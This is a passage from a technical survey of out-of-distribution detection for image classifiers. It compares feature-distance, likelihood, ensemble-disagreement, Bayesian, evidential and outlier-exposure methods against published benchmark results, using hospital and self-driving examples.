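The basic score did little better than guessing on a larger problem. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) measured an average AUROC of 55% with a ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) explains why the Mahalanobis method's results vary so much between networks. The method assumes that the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. In many networks, the lengths of the feature vectors vary far more than this assumption allows. Short vectors then get low anomaly scores whether the input is familiar or not. Plain black images often produce short vectors, so the detector can accept them as familiar.

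One remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the centres and distances. This consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet models. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the best model also accepted 18.4% of a difficult set of unfamiliar ones. The distance still reflects only what the features encode, so if they mostly encode colour, an unknown skin condition with ordinary colours will look familiar.

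A variant called relative Mahalanobis takes the distance to the nearest class and subtracts the distance to the centre of the whole training set. This is meant to improve detection of near anomalies by discounting ways in which an input is unusual for the data set as a whole.

### Distance to the nearest training examples

A class centre can be a poor summary of the class. Suppose the features of the vans in the training data form two clusters 6 units apart, one for front views and one for side views. The class centre lies in the empty space between them. An unfamiliar object whose features fall exactly at that centre has a Mahalanobis score of zero, although the nearest van is about 3 units away.

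The nearest-neighbour score avoids this by measuring the distance to individual training examples. Sun and colleagues first scale each feature vector to length one, giving z(x) = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖. The score is the distance to the k-th closest training example:

rₖ(x) = ‖z(x) − z₍ₖ₎‖

With k = 1, a single odd training example could make everything near it look familiar. With a larger k, an input needs several training examples nearby to look familiar. Scaling also helps here, and in one ImageNet test it reduced the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted as familiar by 61 percentage points.

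On an ordinary ResNet-50, the nearest-neighbour score had an average AUROC of 84%, slightly below the energy score's 86%. It was much better on close-up textures (97% against 86%) and worse on one set of scenes (74% against 83%). The paper's best average, 91%, came from a network trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of each class closer together. That result is less useful to a hospital that has bought an already trained model.

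*CORE* (2026) describes how, when there are many features, a few training examples become the nearest neighbours of a disproportionate number of inputs. An unfamiliar input near one of these "hubs" can look deceptively close to the familiar data.

### Likelihood from a generative model

A more direct approach is to train a generative model, which learns the distribution of the inputs, and flag any input with a low likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2018 that such models can rate unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones. Liu and colleagues list results for several generative models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers. One had an AUROC of 0.43, meaning that when a CIFAR-10 image was paired with a house number, it rated the house number as more likely 57% of the time. Two others reached 0.64 and 0.67, compared with 0.91 for the energy of an ordinary classifier.

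One reason is that the most likely input may not be a typical one. Suppose the familiar images are pure noise, with each of their 3,072 pixel values independently following a bell curve around mid-grey. A plain mid-grey image has the highest likelihood because every pixel is at the peak of its curve, but the noise would almost never produce it. A likelihood threshold would still accept it as familiar. Comparing the likelihood with that from a second, more general model can help, and relative Mahalanobis distance applies a similar correction to features.

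### Running costs and settings

Scores based on outputs need almost no extra computation, because the network has already computed the logits. In the ImageNet test by Sun and colleagues, confidence and energy each took 7.0 milliseconds per image, nearest neighbours took 10.3 and Mahalanobis took 35.8. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) reports a wider gap with ResNet-50, where generalised entropy took 0.6 milliseconds and relative Mahalanobis with scaled features took 65.

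They attribute the heavy computation to a large matrix calculation for every class, which takes about 4.2 billion multiplications with 1,000 classes and 2,048 features. Most of this computation is avoidable because all classes share one covariance matrix. A program can transform the new feature vector once and then measure ordinary distances to class centres that it transformed in advance, which takes about 6 million multiplications.

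Memory is the bigger problem for nearest-neighbour methods. Storing a feature vector for each of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images takes about 10 gigabytes. However, Sun and colleagues got nearly the same results with a random 1% of the images.

Confidence, ordinary entropy and maximum logit have no settings apart from the alarm threshold. Energy can include a temperature, but Liu and colleagues found that raising it above 1 made detection worse, so they recommend 1. The number of neighbours, k, depends on the size of the stored data. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet, or k = 10 when they stored 1% of the ImageNet images.

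The best layer is harder to choose because it depends on the anomalies. Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers often detected certain unfamiliar images better than the last layer. In *Catalyst* (2026), Hassan, Ngo and colleagues found earlier layers less informative for their method. *MM++* (2026) avoids this choice by combining the last layer with several intermediate ones.

A developer should choose these settings without using the anomalies the system will later face. Pasarkar and Dieng used images of random noise as substitutes, but acknowledge that noise may not resemble what a deployed system encounters. Krumpl and colleagues tuned their methods on a validation set that included unfamiliar images. A hospital may have no such set, so it should expect somewhat worse results from any method with many settings.

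### Rankings in 2025 and 2026

Pasarkar and Dieng compared 12 scores, including their own. The table gives the AUROC in percent for five of them. The ImageNet figures are averages over three network designs. The near test uses unlisted classes that closely resemble listed ones.

| Score | CIFAR-10 average | ImageNet average | ImageNet near test | ImageNet textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 89.8 | 81.7 | 70.9 | 83.6 |
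| Generalised entropy | 90.3 | 85.4 | 71.6 | 88.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 92.2 | 79.1 | 57.5 | 93.7 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, scaled features | 91.4 | 86.8 | 72.6 | 89.3 |
| Vendi Novelty Score | 93.1 | 88.5 | 75.2 | 92.0 |

Nearest neighbours came second of these five on CIFAR-10 but last on ImageNet, even though they were the best on textures. No score did well on the near test, where the best method beat confidence by only about four points.

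The Vendi Novelty Score measures how much a new input would increase the diversity of each class's training features, giving more weight to classes to which the model assigns higher probability. It took only about 0.2 milliseconds longer per image than generalised entropy. Two methods that rescale a network's internal activations beat it on ResNet-50 but did much worse on transformers, a newer family of networks.

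Other new scores also combine several signals. Catalyst multiplies an existing score, such as energy, by a factor based on how strongly the network's last feature maps respond. Hassan and colleagues combined Catalyst with a method that clips extreme activations, which raised ResNet-50's average AUROC on four ImageNet test sets from 87% with plain energy to 96%. The gains over the best earlier method were small when the task was to tell CIFAR-10 images from the similar images in CIFAR-100. *MahaVar* (2026) measures how much an input's distances to the class centres vary. *TriScore* (2026) combines energy with probes of the decision boundary and a check on whether the model responds consistently to altered versions of the image.

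The ranking of the older output scores still varies between tests. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an AUROC for maximum logit of 91% on unfamiliar nature photographs and 73% on the near test. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) improved on maximum logit by adding some of the next-largest logits. With this change, the share of unfamiliar ImageNet images that passed as familiar fell by 6.73%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026) compares three output scores on bird photographs. Maximum logit was the best in one test, with an AUROC of 84% against 82% for entropy and 79% for confidence. In another setting with the same birds, it was the worst at 78%, and entropy was the best at 81%.

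The ranking of methods also depends on how the model was trained. Krumpl and colleagues applied their 21 methods to 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with different recipes. Detection improved with classification accuracy up to the level of the standard recipe, about 76%, and then declined slightly. Some modern recipes blend training images, which improves accuracy but narrows the range of the largest logits, so the logits of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more. Scores based on outputs or on particular activation patterns worsened most, scores based on the geometry of the features were more stable, and no method was best for every recipe.

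*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) warns that both output and distance scores get worse when all the training data come from one narrow domain, such as medical imaging. Standard benchmarks do not reveal this because their training photographs are varied. *SABRE* (2026) questions whether a detector's benchmark performance is stable enough to rely on in deployment, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that such scores measure the wrong quantity. A hospital or carmaker therefore has to test the candidate scores on its own network, with unfamiliar cases that it did not use to choose the settings.

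## Anomaly scores from disagreement between models

The amount of disagreement between several models can also serve as an anomaly score. Li and Hoiem argue that the training loss controls a network's output only near the training examples. Networks trained on the same data can therefore agree on familiar inputs but disagree on unfamiliar ones. Suppose a carmaker trains four networks that differ only in their random starting weights. All four label a van correctly, because training penalised every other answer. Training did not determine their answer for an armchair, so two may label it a vehicle and two a pedestrian.

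### Splitting entropy into two parts

Models can be uncertain without disagreeing, so the score has to separate disagreement from uncertainty that the models share. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (Haas and Hüllermeier, 2025) sets out the usual way to do this with entropy. Let M be the number of models and pₘ(k) the probability that model m gives to class k.

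1. Average the models' probabilities for each class: p̄(k) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(k).
2. Compute the entropy of this average, H(p̄). This is the total uncertainty.
3. Compute the entropy of each model's own probabilities and average the results: (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ). This is the aleatoric part.
4. Subtract the average entropy from the total. The remainder is the epistemic part.

In step 3, fixing one model removes any doubt about which model is right and leaves only that model's uncertainty about the label. The remainder in step 4 is therefore the uncertainty about the label that would disappear, on average, if we learned which model was right. This is called the mutual information between the model and the label.

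A short derivation shows why it measures disagreement. Replacing the first p̄(k) in the entropy formula with its definition gives

H(p̄) = −Σₖ p̄(k) log p̄(k) = (1/M) Σₘ [ −Σₖ pₘ(k) log p̄(k) ]

Subtracting the average entropy then leaves

mutual information = (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘ(k) log( pₘ(k) / p̄(k) )

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far model m's probabilities are from the average. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they are identical. Mutual information is therefore zero exactly when all the models give the same probabilities.

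The table gives three worked examples with four models and two classes. The logarithms are base 2, so the values are in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty.

| Probability each model gives to the first class | Total | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 99%, 99%, 1%, 1% | 1 | 0.92 less than total: 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 99%, 99%, 99%, 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

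The first row could be a scan with a shadow that looks equally like a scar and a tumour. All four models have learned that such shadows can be either, so each gives 50/50 probabilities. The second row could be the armchair, with two models confident that it is a vehicle and two confident that it is a pedestrian. Mutual information can distinguish the scan from the armchair, but confidence and entropy computed from the averaged probabilities cannot, because the average is 50/50 in both cases. *JUCAL* (2026) uses the same contrast to motivate correcting the two kinds of uncertainty separately.

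The low average entropy for the armchair does not mean that its correct label is clear. It means only that each model was confident.

An experiment on hospital records shows a moderate benefit from the split. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) tested a five-member ensemble on familiar records from intensive-care patients and unfamiliar records from newborns. Low confidence separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.701, compared with 0.752 for mutual information. The experiment used only one trained ensemble, so it doesn't show how much the gap would vary between training runs.

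### Deep ensembles

The most direct way to get several predictions is to train several networks. A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same architecture, each trained from different random starting weights and with the training examples in a different order. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) introduced the method as a simple alternative to Bayesian neural networks. Ensembles were already commonly used to improve accuracy, but the paper was, to its authors' knowledge, the first to study how useful they are for estimating uncertainty.

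An ensemble of ten models needs about ten times as much training, storage and computation per input as a single model. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (November 2026) report in *probly*, a software library and benchmark, that training took about 3 hours for a single ImageNet model and 25 hours for an ensemble. Sun and colleagues measured a run time of 7 milliseconds for one ResNet-50, so ten run one after another would take 70 milliseconds. Running them in parallel reduces the wait but not the total computation.

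Some ensembles share weights between members to save computing resources. A sub-ensemble trains one network body with ten separate output layers. BatchEnsemble keeps one set of weights and gives each member a small set of multipliers that rescale them. Sharing weights limits how much the members can differ, which can make their disagreement a weaker sign of an anomaly.

### Monte Carlo dropout and Bayesian networks

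Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of a network's activations to zero at each step. Developers normally turn it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on and running the same input many times, so each run uses a different random part of the network. The spread of the answers then serves as the measure of disagreement.

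Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network but many runs per input. Hofman, Damke and colleagues used 100 runs with half the activations set to zero. At 7 milliseconds each, 100 consecutive runs would take 0.7 seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels 19 metres in that time.

Gal and Ghahramani justified the method as an approximation to Bayesian inference. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over its weights w, called the posterior, which reflects how well each setting of the weights fits the training data D. Its prediction averages over all settings:

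p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so practical methods approximate it:

- Variational inference learns an average and a standard deviation for each weight, which doubles the number of values to train. At run time, the program draws many sets of weights and runs the network with each.
- The Laplace approximation starts from a finished network and fits a bell curve around its weights. Developers often apply it only to the last layer, which makes it much cheaper.
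- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples that follow the true posterior more closely, but it is expensive and sensitive to its settings.

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) explains why full ensembles tend to give the best uncertainty estimates. Separately trained networks can settle on quite different solutions that fit the data equally well, whereas many methods that need less computation explore variations of one solution. Bayesian theory implies that with unlimited data the posterior narrows and epistemic uncertainty vanishes, which is one reason to ask whether disagreement remains useful as training sets grow.

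### Distance-aware networks

Some methods aim for similar uncertainty estimates from a single run of one network. The best known is the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which makes two changes to an ordinary classifier:

1. It limits how much each hidden layer can stretch distances. Together with connections that carry each layer's input forward, this keeps inputs that differ from ending up with nearly the same features.
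2. It replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

The first change matters because the output layer measures distance between features. If the hidden layers gave an armchair almost the same features as a van, the Gaussian process would assign the armchair the same low uncertainty as a familiar van. After running the rest of the network once, a program can draw 100 predictions from the output layer and compute mutual information as for an ensemble. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) reported results competitive with a deep ensemble at the speed of one network.

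Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) places a similar restriction on the hidden layers during training, then fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class. An input gets a high anomaly score if its features fall in a region of low density. This is close to the Mahalanobis score, except that DDU's restriction on the hidden layers prepares the network for this kind of scoring.

### Evidential networks

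An evidential network also runs once per input, and it is trained to output its uncertainty directly. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, describe the standard design. For each of K classes, the network outputs an amount of evidence eₖ, which is zero or more. The class probabilities and the uncertainty u are then

αₖ = eₖ + 1,  S = Σₖ αₖ,  p̂ₖ = αₖ / S,  u = K / S

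With three classes, evidence of 27, 0 and 0 gives the first class a probability of 93%, with an overall uncertainty of 0.1. Evidence of 9, 9 and 9, as for an ambiguous but familiar scan, gives each class 33% with the same uncertainty. With no evidence, each class still gets 33% but the uncertainty is 1, which is the desired output for an unfamiliar image, such as one of an armchair.

Training labels show which class is correct, but not how much evidence the network should assign to an input. Tang and colleagues point out that the standard training penalty applies only to evidence for the wrong classes. The network can therefore reduce its loss by inflating evidence for the correct class, and may then assign large amounts of evidence even to random noise. Their version penalises evidence for every class.

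Other critics doubt the uncertainty values themselves. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found that the learned epistemic uncertainty does not vanish with infinite data, although it should. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, conclude that this uncertainty is meaningful only in relative terms.

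### When all the models make the same mistake

If all four networks label the armchair a vehicle with 99% confidence, as in the third row of the table above, both the total uncertainty and the mutual information are near zero, so the ensemble does not flag the armchair as an anomaly. This can easily happen, because the members share their training data, their list of classes and usually their architecture. If every large solid object in the training scenes was a vehicle, all four may have learned to label any such object a vehicle.

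Ensembles of ReLU networks have a further problem far from the training data. The theorem of Hein and colleagues implies that each member's confidence approaches 100% as an input grows in magnitude, so if the members favour the same class, their disagreement shrinks to zero. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that replace engineering simulations, notes that ensemble disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs. Developers therefore have to test whether disagreement rises on unfamiliar inputs.

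Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) found a clear case where disagreement failed to capture uncertainty. Their paper, *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested networks that process graphs (linked data, such as molecules and road maps) on eight data sets. The separately trained models in an ensemble converged to nearly the same predictions, which the researchers call epistemic collapse. On the graph classification tasks, ensembles assigned below 1% more probability to the correct labels than a single model did, compared with about 20% more in well-known image studies.

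When the ensemble estimated traffic speeds, its uncertainty was low across the whole road map and sometimes peaked at places where the speed was in the training data. Using ten members instead of five made almost no difference on the other data sets, and the gains were no larger under covariate shift. Vieira and colleagues link the collapse in disagreement to the way these networks repeatedly combine information from neighbouring points, which smooths out differences. The result may not apply to image classifiers, but it shows that different starting weights don't guarantee different answers.

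### The probly benchmark

Hofman, Damke and colleagues compared 23 methods against a single ordinary model on ImageNet. Every method used a ResNet-50 that started from pretrained weights, and the scores are averages over three runs. The near test combined classes chosen for their resemblance to ImageNet classes with images that people had checked individually for ImageNet objects. The far test combined photographs of plants and animals with close-up textures.

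The benchmark also measured how well each method chose which answers to withhold on familiar images. The system withholds its most uncertain answers first, and the score is the accuracy on the remaining answers, averaged over all withholding rates. All figures in the table are percentages, and the near and far columns give the AUROC.

| Method | Withholding answers | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
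| Credal wrapper | 93.0 | 80.0 | 82.8 |
| Laplace approximation | 91.6 | 78.5 | 82.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 93.5 | 78.3 | 82.0 |
| Temperature scaling | 91.4 | 78.8 | 80.3 |
| DDU | 92.8 | 68.1 | 79.8 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.1 | 77.3 | 78.0 |
| Single model | 92.7 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| Variational Bayesian network | 93.0 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| SNGP | 89.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Evidential network | 90.7 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
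| Posterior network (evidential) | 87.9 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

Only six of the 23 methods beat the single model at withholding answers, and the best of them, the deep ensemble, did so by less than one point. The ensemble's lead was 4.1 points on far images but only 0.6 on near images. The two evidential methods were among the worst on both tests, and the posterior network did little better than guessing.

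Running ten networks takes a lot of computation for a four-point gain. Temperature scaling of a single model achieved more than half of that gain on far images and slightly beat the ensemble on near ones. The benchmark left out energy, maximum logit and nearest-neighbour scores, so it does not show whether an ensemble beats these better single-network scores.

The ensemble may have been at a disadvantage on ImageNet, because its members started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through randomness in later training. On CIFAR-10, where the members started from different random weights, the ensemble raised the near AUROC from 87.2% to 90.1% and the far AUROC from 91.2% to 92.8%. The data sets differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting weights. An ensemble trained with a loss designed to increase diversity among its members did worse than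 the ordinary ensemble on CIFAR-10, with a near AUROC of 87.9% and a far AUROC of 91.4%.

Hofman, Damke and colleagues recommend deep ensembles for users who need good results on every task, and DDU when computation is limited. With CIFAR-10, DDU nearly matched the ensemble on near images and slightly beat it on far ones. But on ImageNet's near test it was almost ten points worse than the single model, so a hospital worried about unlisted diseases that resemble listed ones should be wary of it.

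### Different measures for different tasks

How disagreement is measured can matter as much as the method that produces it. The credal wrapper in the table uses the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probability from any network, then finds the lowest and highest entropy possible within those limits. Its anomaly score is the gap between the two entropies. Changing only the measure of disagreement raised the near AUROC from 78.3% to 80.0%.

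Measures that consider only the predicted class, such as the zero-one measure, detect anomalies much less well. Suppose two models give a disease a probability of 90% and two give it 60%. Mutual information is 0.09 bits, but the zero-one measure is zero because all four models predict the same class. On the individually checked near images, replacing mutual information with the zero-one measure cut the deep ensemble's AUROC from 84.9% to 78.0%. The choice of measure made little difference when deciding which answers the system should withhold.

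Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* that no single measure of uncertainty is best for every purpose. In their experiments, mutual information was the best of three measures at detecting unfamiliar images. An ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 86.0% using mutual information, 85.2% using squared differences between probabilities and 76.2% using the zero-one measure. They caution that the ranking may depend on the kind of unfamiliar input.

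They proved that the best order for withholding answers is by expected loss. Total uncertainty is an estimate of that loss when it is based on the same loss function used to score the task. The zero-one measure worked best on their image data for choosing which new examples to label. In the later *probly* benchmark, however, total uncertainty did better than epistemic uncertainty for this purpose on tabular data, so that recommendation is less secure.

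A hospital can compute total uncertainty and mutual information from the same ensemble with almost no extra computation. The ambiguous scan has a total uncertainty of 1 bit and a mutual information of zero, so a system that used only mutual information would accept a diagnosis no better than a coin toss. The separate thresholds that Dietterich suggests would catch both the scan and the armchair.

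## Why uncertainty and unfamiliarity can differ, and whether training on outliers helps

Almost every score described so far, from confidence to ensemble disagreement, comes from networks trained only to distinguish known classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues argue that this is the wrong starting point, because uncertainty about which known label fits an input differs from the probability that the input comes from outside the training distribution. They see no small change to the score that would make it measure the second instead of the first.

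A network can learn to separate cars from trucks without learning how dogs differ from either. Li and colleagues trained a small network on the cars and trucks in CIFAR-10, then tested it on images of dogs. The network confidently labelled the dogs as trucks. Its confidence on dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two groups.

### What a detector would need to estimate

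Let p(x) be the density of an input x among familiar inputs, q(x) its density among unfamiliar ones, and π the share of all inputs that are unfamiliar. Bayes' rule gives the quantity that a detector needs:

P(unfamiliar | x) = π q(x) / (π q(x) + (1 − π) p(x))

A classifier estimates something else:

P(y = k | x, familiar)

The probability a classifier assigns to a class is conditional on the input being familiar. For a classifier that distinguishes cars from trucks, a 99% probability of "truck" means that if the picture shows one of the two, it is almost certainly a truck. The classifier may reasonably give the same probability to a picture of a large grey dog, because the probability doesn't indicate whether the picture shows a car or a truck at all.

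Feature distances and likelihoods come closer because they approximate p(x), which appears in the formula, but they still leave out q(x). Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar values that follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar values that follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best model of the familiar data is a bell curve centred on 0, and using distance from 0 as the anomaly score gives an AUROC of 0.855. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it fit the familiar data very badly, yet the AUROC rises to 0.921 because the score now increases from left to right.

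The shift helps only if we already know that the anomalies lie on the right. If they lay around −2, the same shift would give an AUROC of 0.079. When nothing is known about q(x), people commonly treat it as flat, and then the ranking depends on p(x) alone. This is a reasonable defence of density methods, but whether a distribution is flat depends on the units. For example, a flat distribution over brightness is not flat over the logarithm of brightness.

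### Ambiguous familiar inputs and confident mistakes

Uncertainty and unfamiliarity can differ in two ways. First, a model can be uncertain about a familiar input because its label is unclear. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from more than one of its 1,000 classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse on it. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these images and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the 1,000. Scores based on the models' outputs separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The photographs with several valid labels are familiar, since they come from the same collection as the training data, but the models were uncertain about them because more than one label was correct.

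Disagreement between models can help with such photographs, but not with the second case, an unfamiliar input that every model confidently misreads.

Li and colleagues measured how often 14 ImageNet models let unfamiliar images pass as familiar, using three test sets of ImageNet-OOD, nature photographs and close-up textures. They set each threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. With confidence as the score, an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar images also passed. Maximum logit, entropy and energy each missed over 60% on average. An ordinary ResNet-50 using confidence missed 77% of ImageNet-OOD. The largest model, a transformer pretrained on internet-scale image data, missed 56% with confidence and 45% with maximum logit. On one kind of texture, stripes, all the scores did about as well as guessing.

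The same paper also reports a failure with text, but this example is less convincing. A language model was trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Li and colleagues then gave it sentence pairs drawn from image captions. At least 95% of them passed a threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pairs, so detection was no better than random guessing. However, the caption pairs use the same three labels, so this is covariate shift. If the model still classifies them correctly, it should stay confident.

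### What the features retain

Feature-based scores depend on whether the network kept the information that sets an unfamiliar input apart. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. The network had to separate an animal from two kinds of vehicle, which didn't require features that distinguish cats from dogs. The features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

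Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz attribute this kind of loss to a "simplicity bias", the tendency of classifiers to discard information their task doesn't require. For this reason, they suggest that a separate anomaly detector, built from scratch instead of on the classifier's features, may be stronger.

To estimate how much information is lost in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. They call the oracle's remaining error, 1 minus its AUROC, irreducible. On ImageNet-OOD it was still over 5% for the largest model. "Irreducible" is a little strong, because a nonlinear classifier or one that reads earlier layers might do better, but the result shows that greater size had not removed the overlap.

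The oracle's AUROC was far above that of the practical scores, which also shows that the features contained most of the information needed to detect unfamiliar images. Much of the gap came from irrelevant features. The researchers used the unfamiliar images to reduce the features to between 32 and 256 combinations, and the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average across four models. But the combinations that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and nature photographs worse, so a developer who doesn't know which anomalies to expect can't know which features to keep.

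Two papers from 2026 support this diagnosis. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) discusses the objection directly and measures the same gap with a detector that records how a network's features change when parts of the network are switched off. Across 19 tests on seven data sets, a linear classifier with access to the correct labels separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, but no detector fitted only to familiar data closed the gap.

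*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) introduces a test set of 655 images from ImageNet's own validation data that belong to none of ImageNet's classes. It reports FPR95, which normally means the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar when 95% of familiar ones are. This figure was at least 51% for every pairing of eight networks with 21 detectors. Eight vision-language models, which learn from images together with text, did no better. But when one such model also received the names of the unfamiliar classes, the figure fell to 6.0%, so its features were good enough to separate most of the unfamiliar images once it had the right class names.

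Balachandran also found a failure unrelated to this objection. On a collection of scanned documents, a detector's AUROC for identifying memos as unfamiliar was 0.326, well below chance. The test was flawed because memos had been among the training classes. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. A check of 24 standard pairs of data sets found only one suspicious pair, which is hard for other reasons, so this mistake probably doesn't explain the results of Li and colleagues. But it is easy to make in a hospital, where someone may test a detector by treating a diagnosis from its training data as new.

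The objection matters most for near anomalies. Inputs far from the training data often differ in features that the classifier happens to use, and the methods in the *probly* benchmark generally did better on far images than on near ones. Even with the best detector for each test set, the error rate on *Fi-ImageNet-1k* was 16.8 percentage points higher than on the hardest of 14 earlier sets. So a skin-lesion classifier may well catch a misdirected chest X-ray but miss an unlisted skin disease. Given the striped-texture example, even catching the X-ray isn't guaranteed.

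### Training on outliers

If the missing ingredient is knowledge of what lies outside the training data, an obvious remedy is to supply some. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, did this with a large, varied collection of unrelated examples. For a classifier with K classes, the training loss becomes

L = average over familiar (x, y) of [ −log P(y | x) ] + λ × average over outliers x′ of [ −(1/K) Σₖ log P(k | x′) ]

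The first term is the ordinary training loss, which rewards a high probability for the correct class. The second applies only to outliers, which need no labels. It is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the model's output, and it is smallest when the model gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. The weight λ balances the two terms. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

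Suppose the armchair is now one of the outliers, with probabilities of 0.67 for vehicle, 0.24 for pedestrian and 0.09 for road. Its penalty before weighting is 1.41. The penalty would be 3.08 for a more confident output of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and 1.10 for an even split, which is the minimum for three classes. Each training step lowers each logit in proportion to P(k | x′) − 1/K, so a negative value raises it. Training therefore lowers the vehicle logit (0.67 − 0.33 = 0.34) and raises the pedestrian (−0.09) and road (−0.24) logits until the three are equal.

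The researchers trained ordinary classifiers, then continued training for ten passes through the data with the extra term. The outliers for the CIFAR networks came from a collection of 80 million small web images, from which the researchers removed the CIFAR images. They tested on several data sets that were not in the outlier collection. The table shows averages over these tests, as percentages, with confidence as the anomaly score. False alarms are the share of familiar images flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

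| Familiar images | False alarms, ordinary | False alarms, with outliers | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 6.3 | 0.1 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9 | 9.5 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7 | 38.5 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 66.3 | 14.0 | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5 | 28.2 | 66.5 | 90.6 |

These gains are far larger than those from switching between scores or adding ensemble members. Training on outliers also improved calibration when part of the test data was unfamiliar, and it improved detection by generative models. One such model, trained on CIFAR-10, had assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to its own training images. Training on outliers raised its AUROC for detecting the house numbers from 15.8% to 75.8%.

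### Which outliers work

The training outliers have to be real and varied. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to familiar images, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected other anomalies no better than before. Images from a generative network also did poorly. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the false-alarm rate was 32.3% for the ordinary classifier, 37.3% for one trained with generated outliers and 11.8% for one trained with real outliers.

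The variety of outliers mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes reached an average precision of about 78.5%, and one trained with outliers from 30 classes reached 85.1%. Adding more classes barely helped. Cutting the web collection to 50,000 images made almost no difference.

It is less clear how closely the outliers must resemble later anomalies. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a house-number classifier trained with photographs as outliers became better at detecting emojis and letters, which look nothing like photographs. But although the data sets were separate, the many web images used as outliers probably included scenes much like those in the test sets, so some of the "unseen" anomalies may not have been very new.

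Li and colleagues had more mixed results when they trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10, with outliers from 597 other classes. Detection improved on most sets of unfamiliar classes but not on handwritten digits, which differ greatly from photographs. This limitation matters for a carmaker because the object that causes a crash may be one that nobody thought to include among the training outliers.

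The network trained with outliers was also more than 10 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one on images with covariate shift, where the CIFAR-10 labels still applied. These images included digitally distorted photographs and photographs of the same classes from other collections. The extra loss term had trained the network to spread its probabilities evenly across the classes for a wide range of unusual-looking images, including some it could otherwise have classified. A car that can no longer recognize a pedestrian in snow is less safe, even if its anomaly detector has improved.

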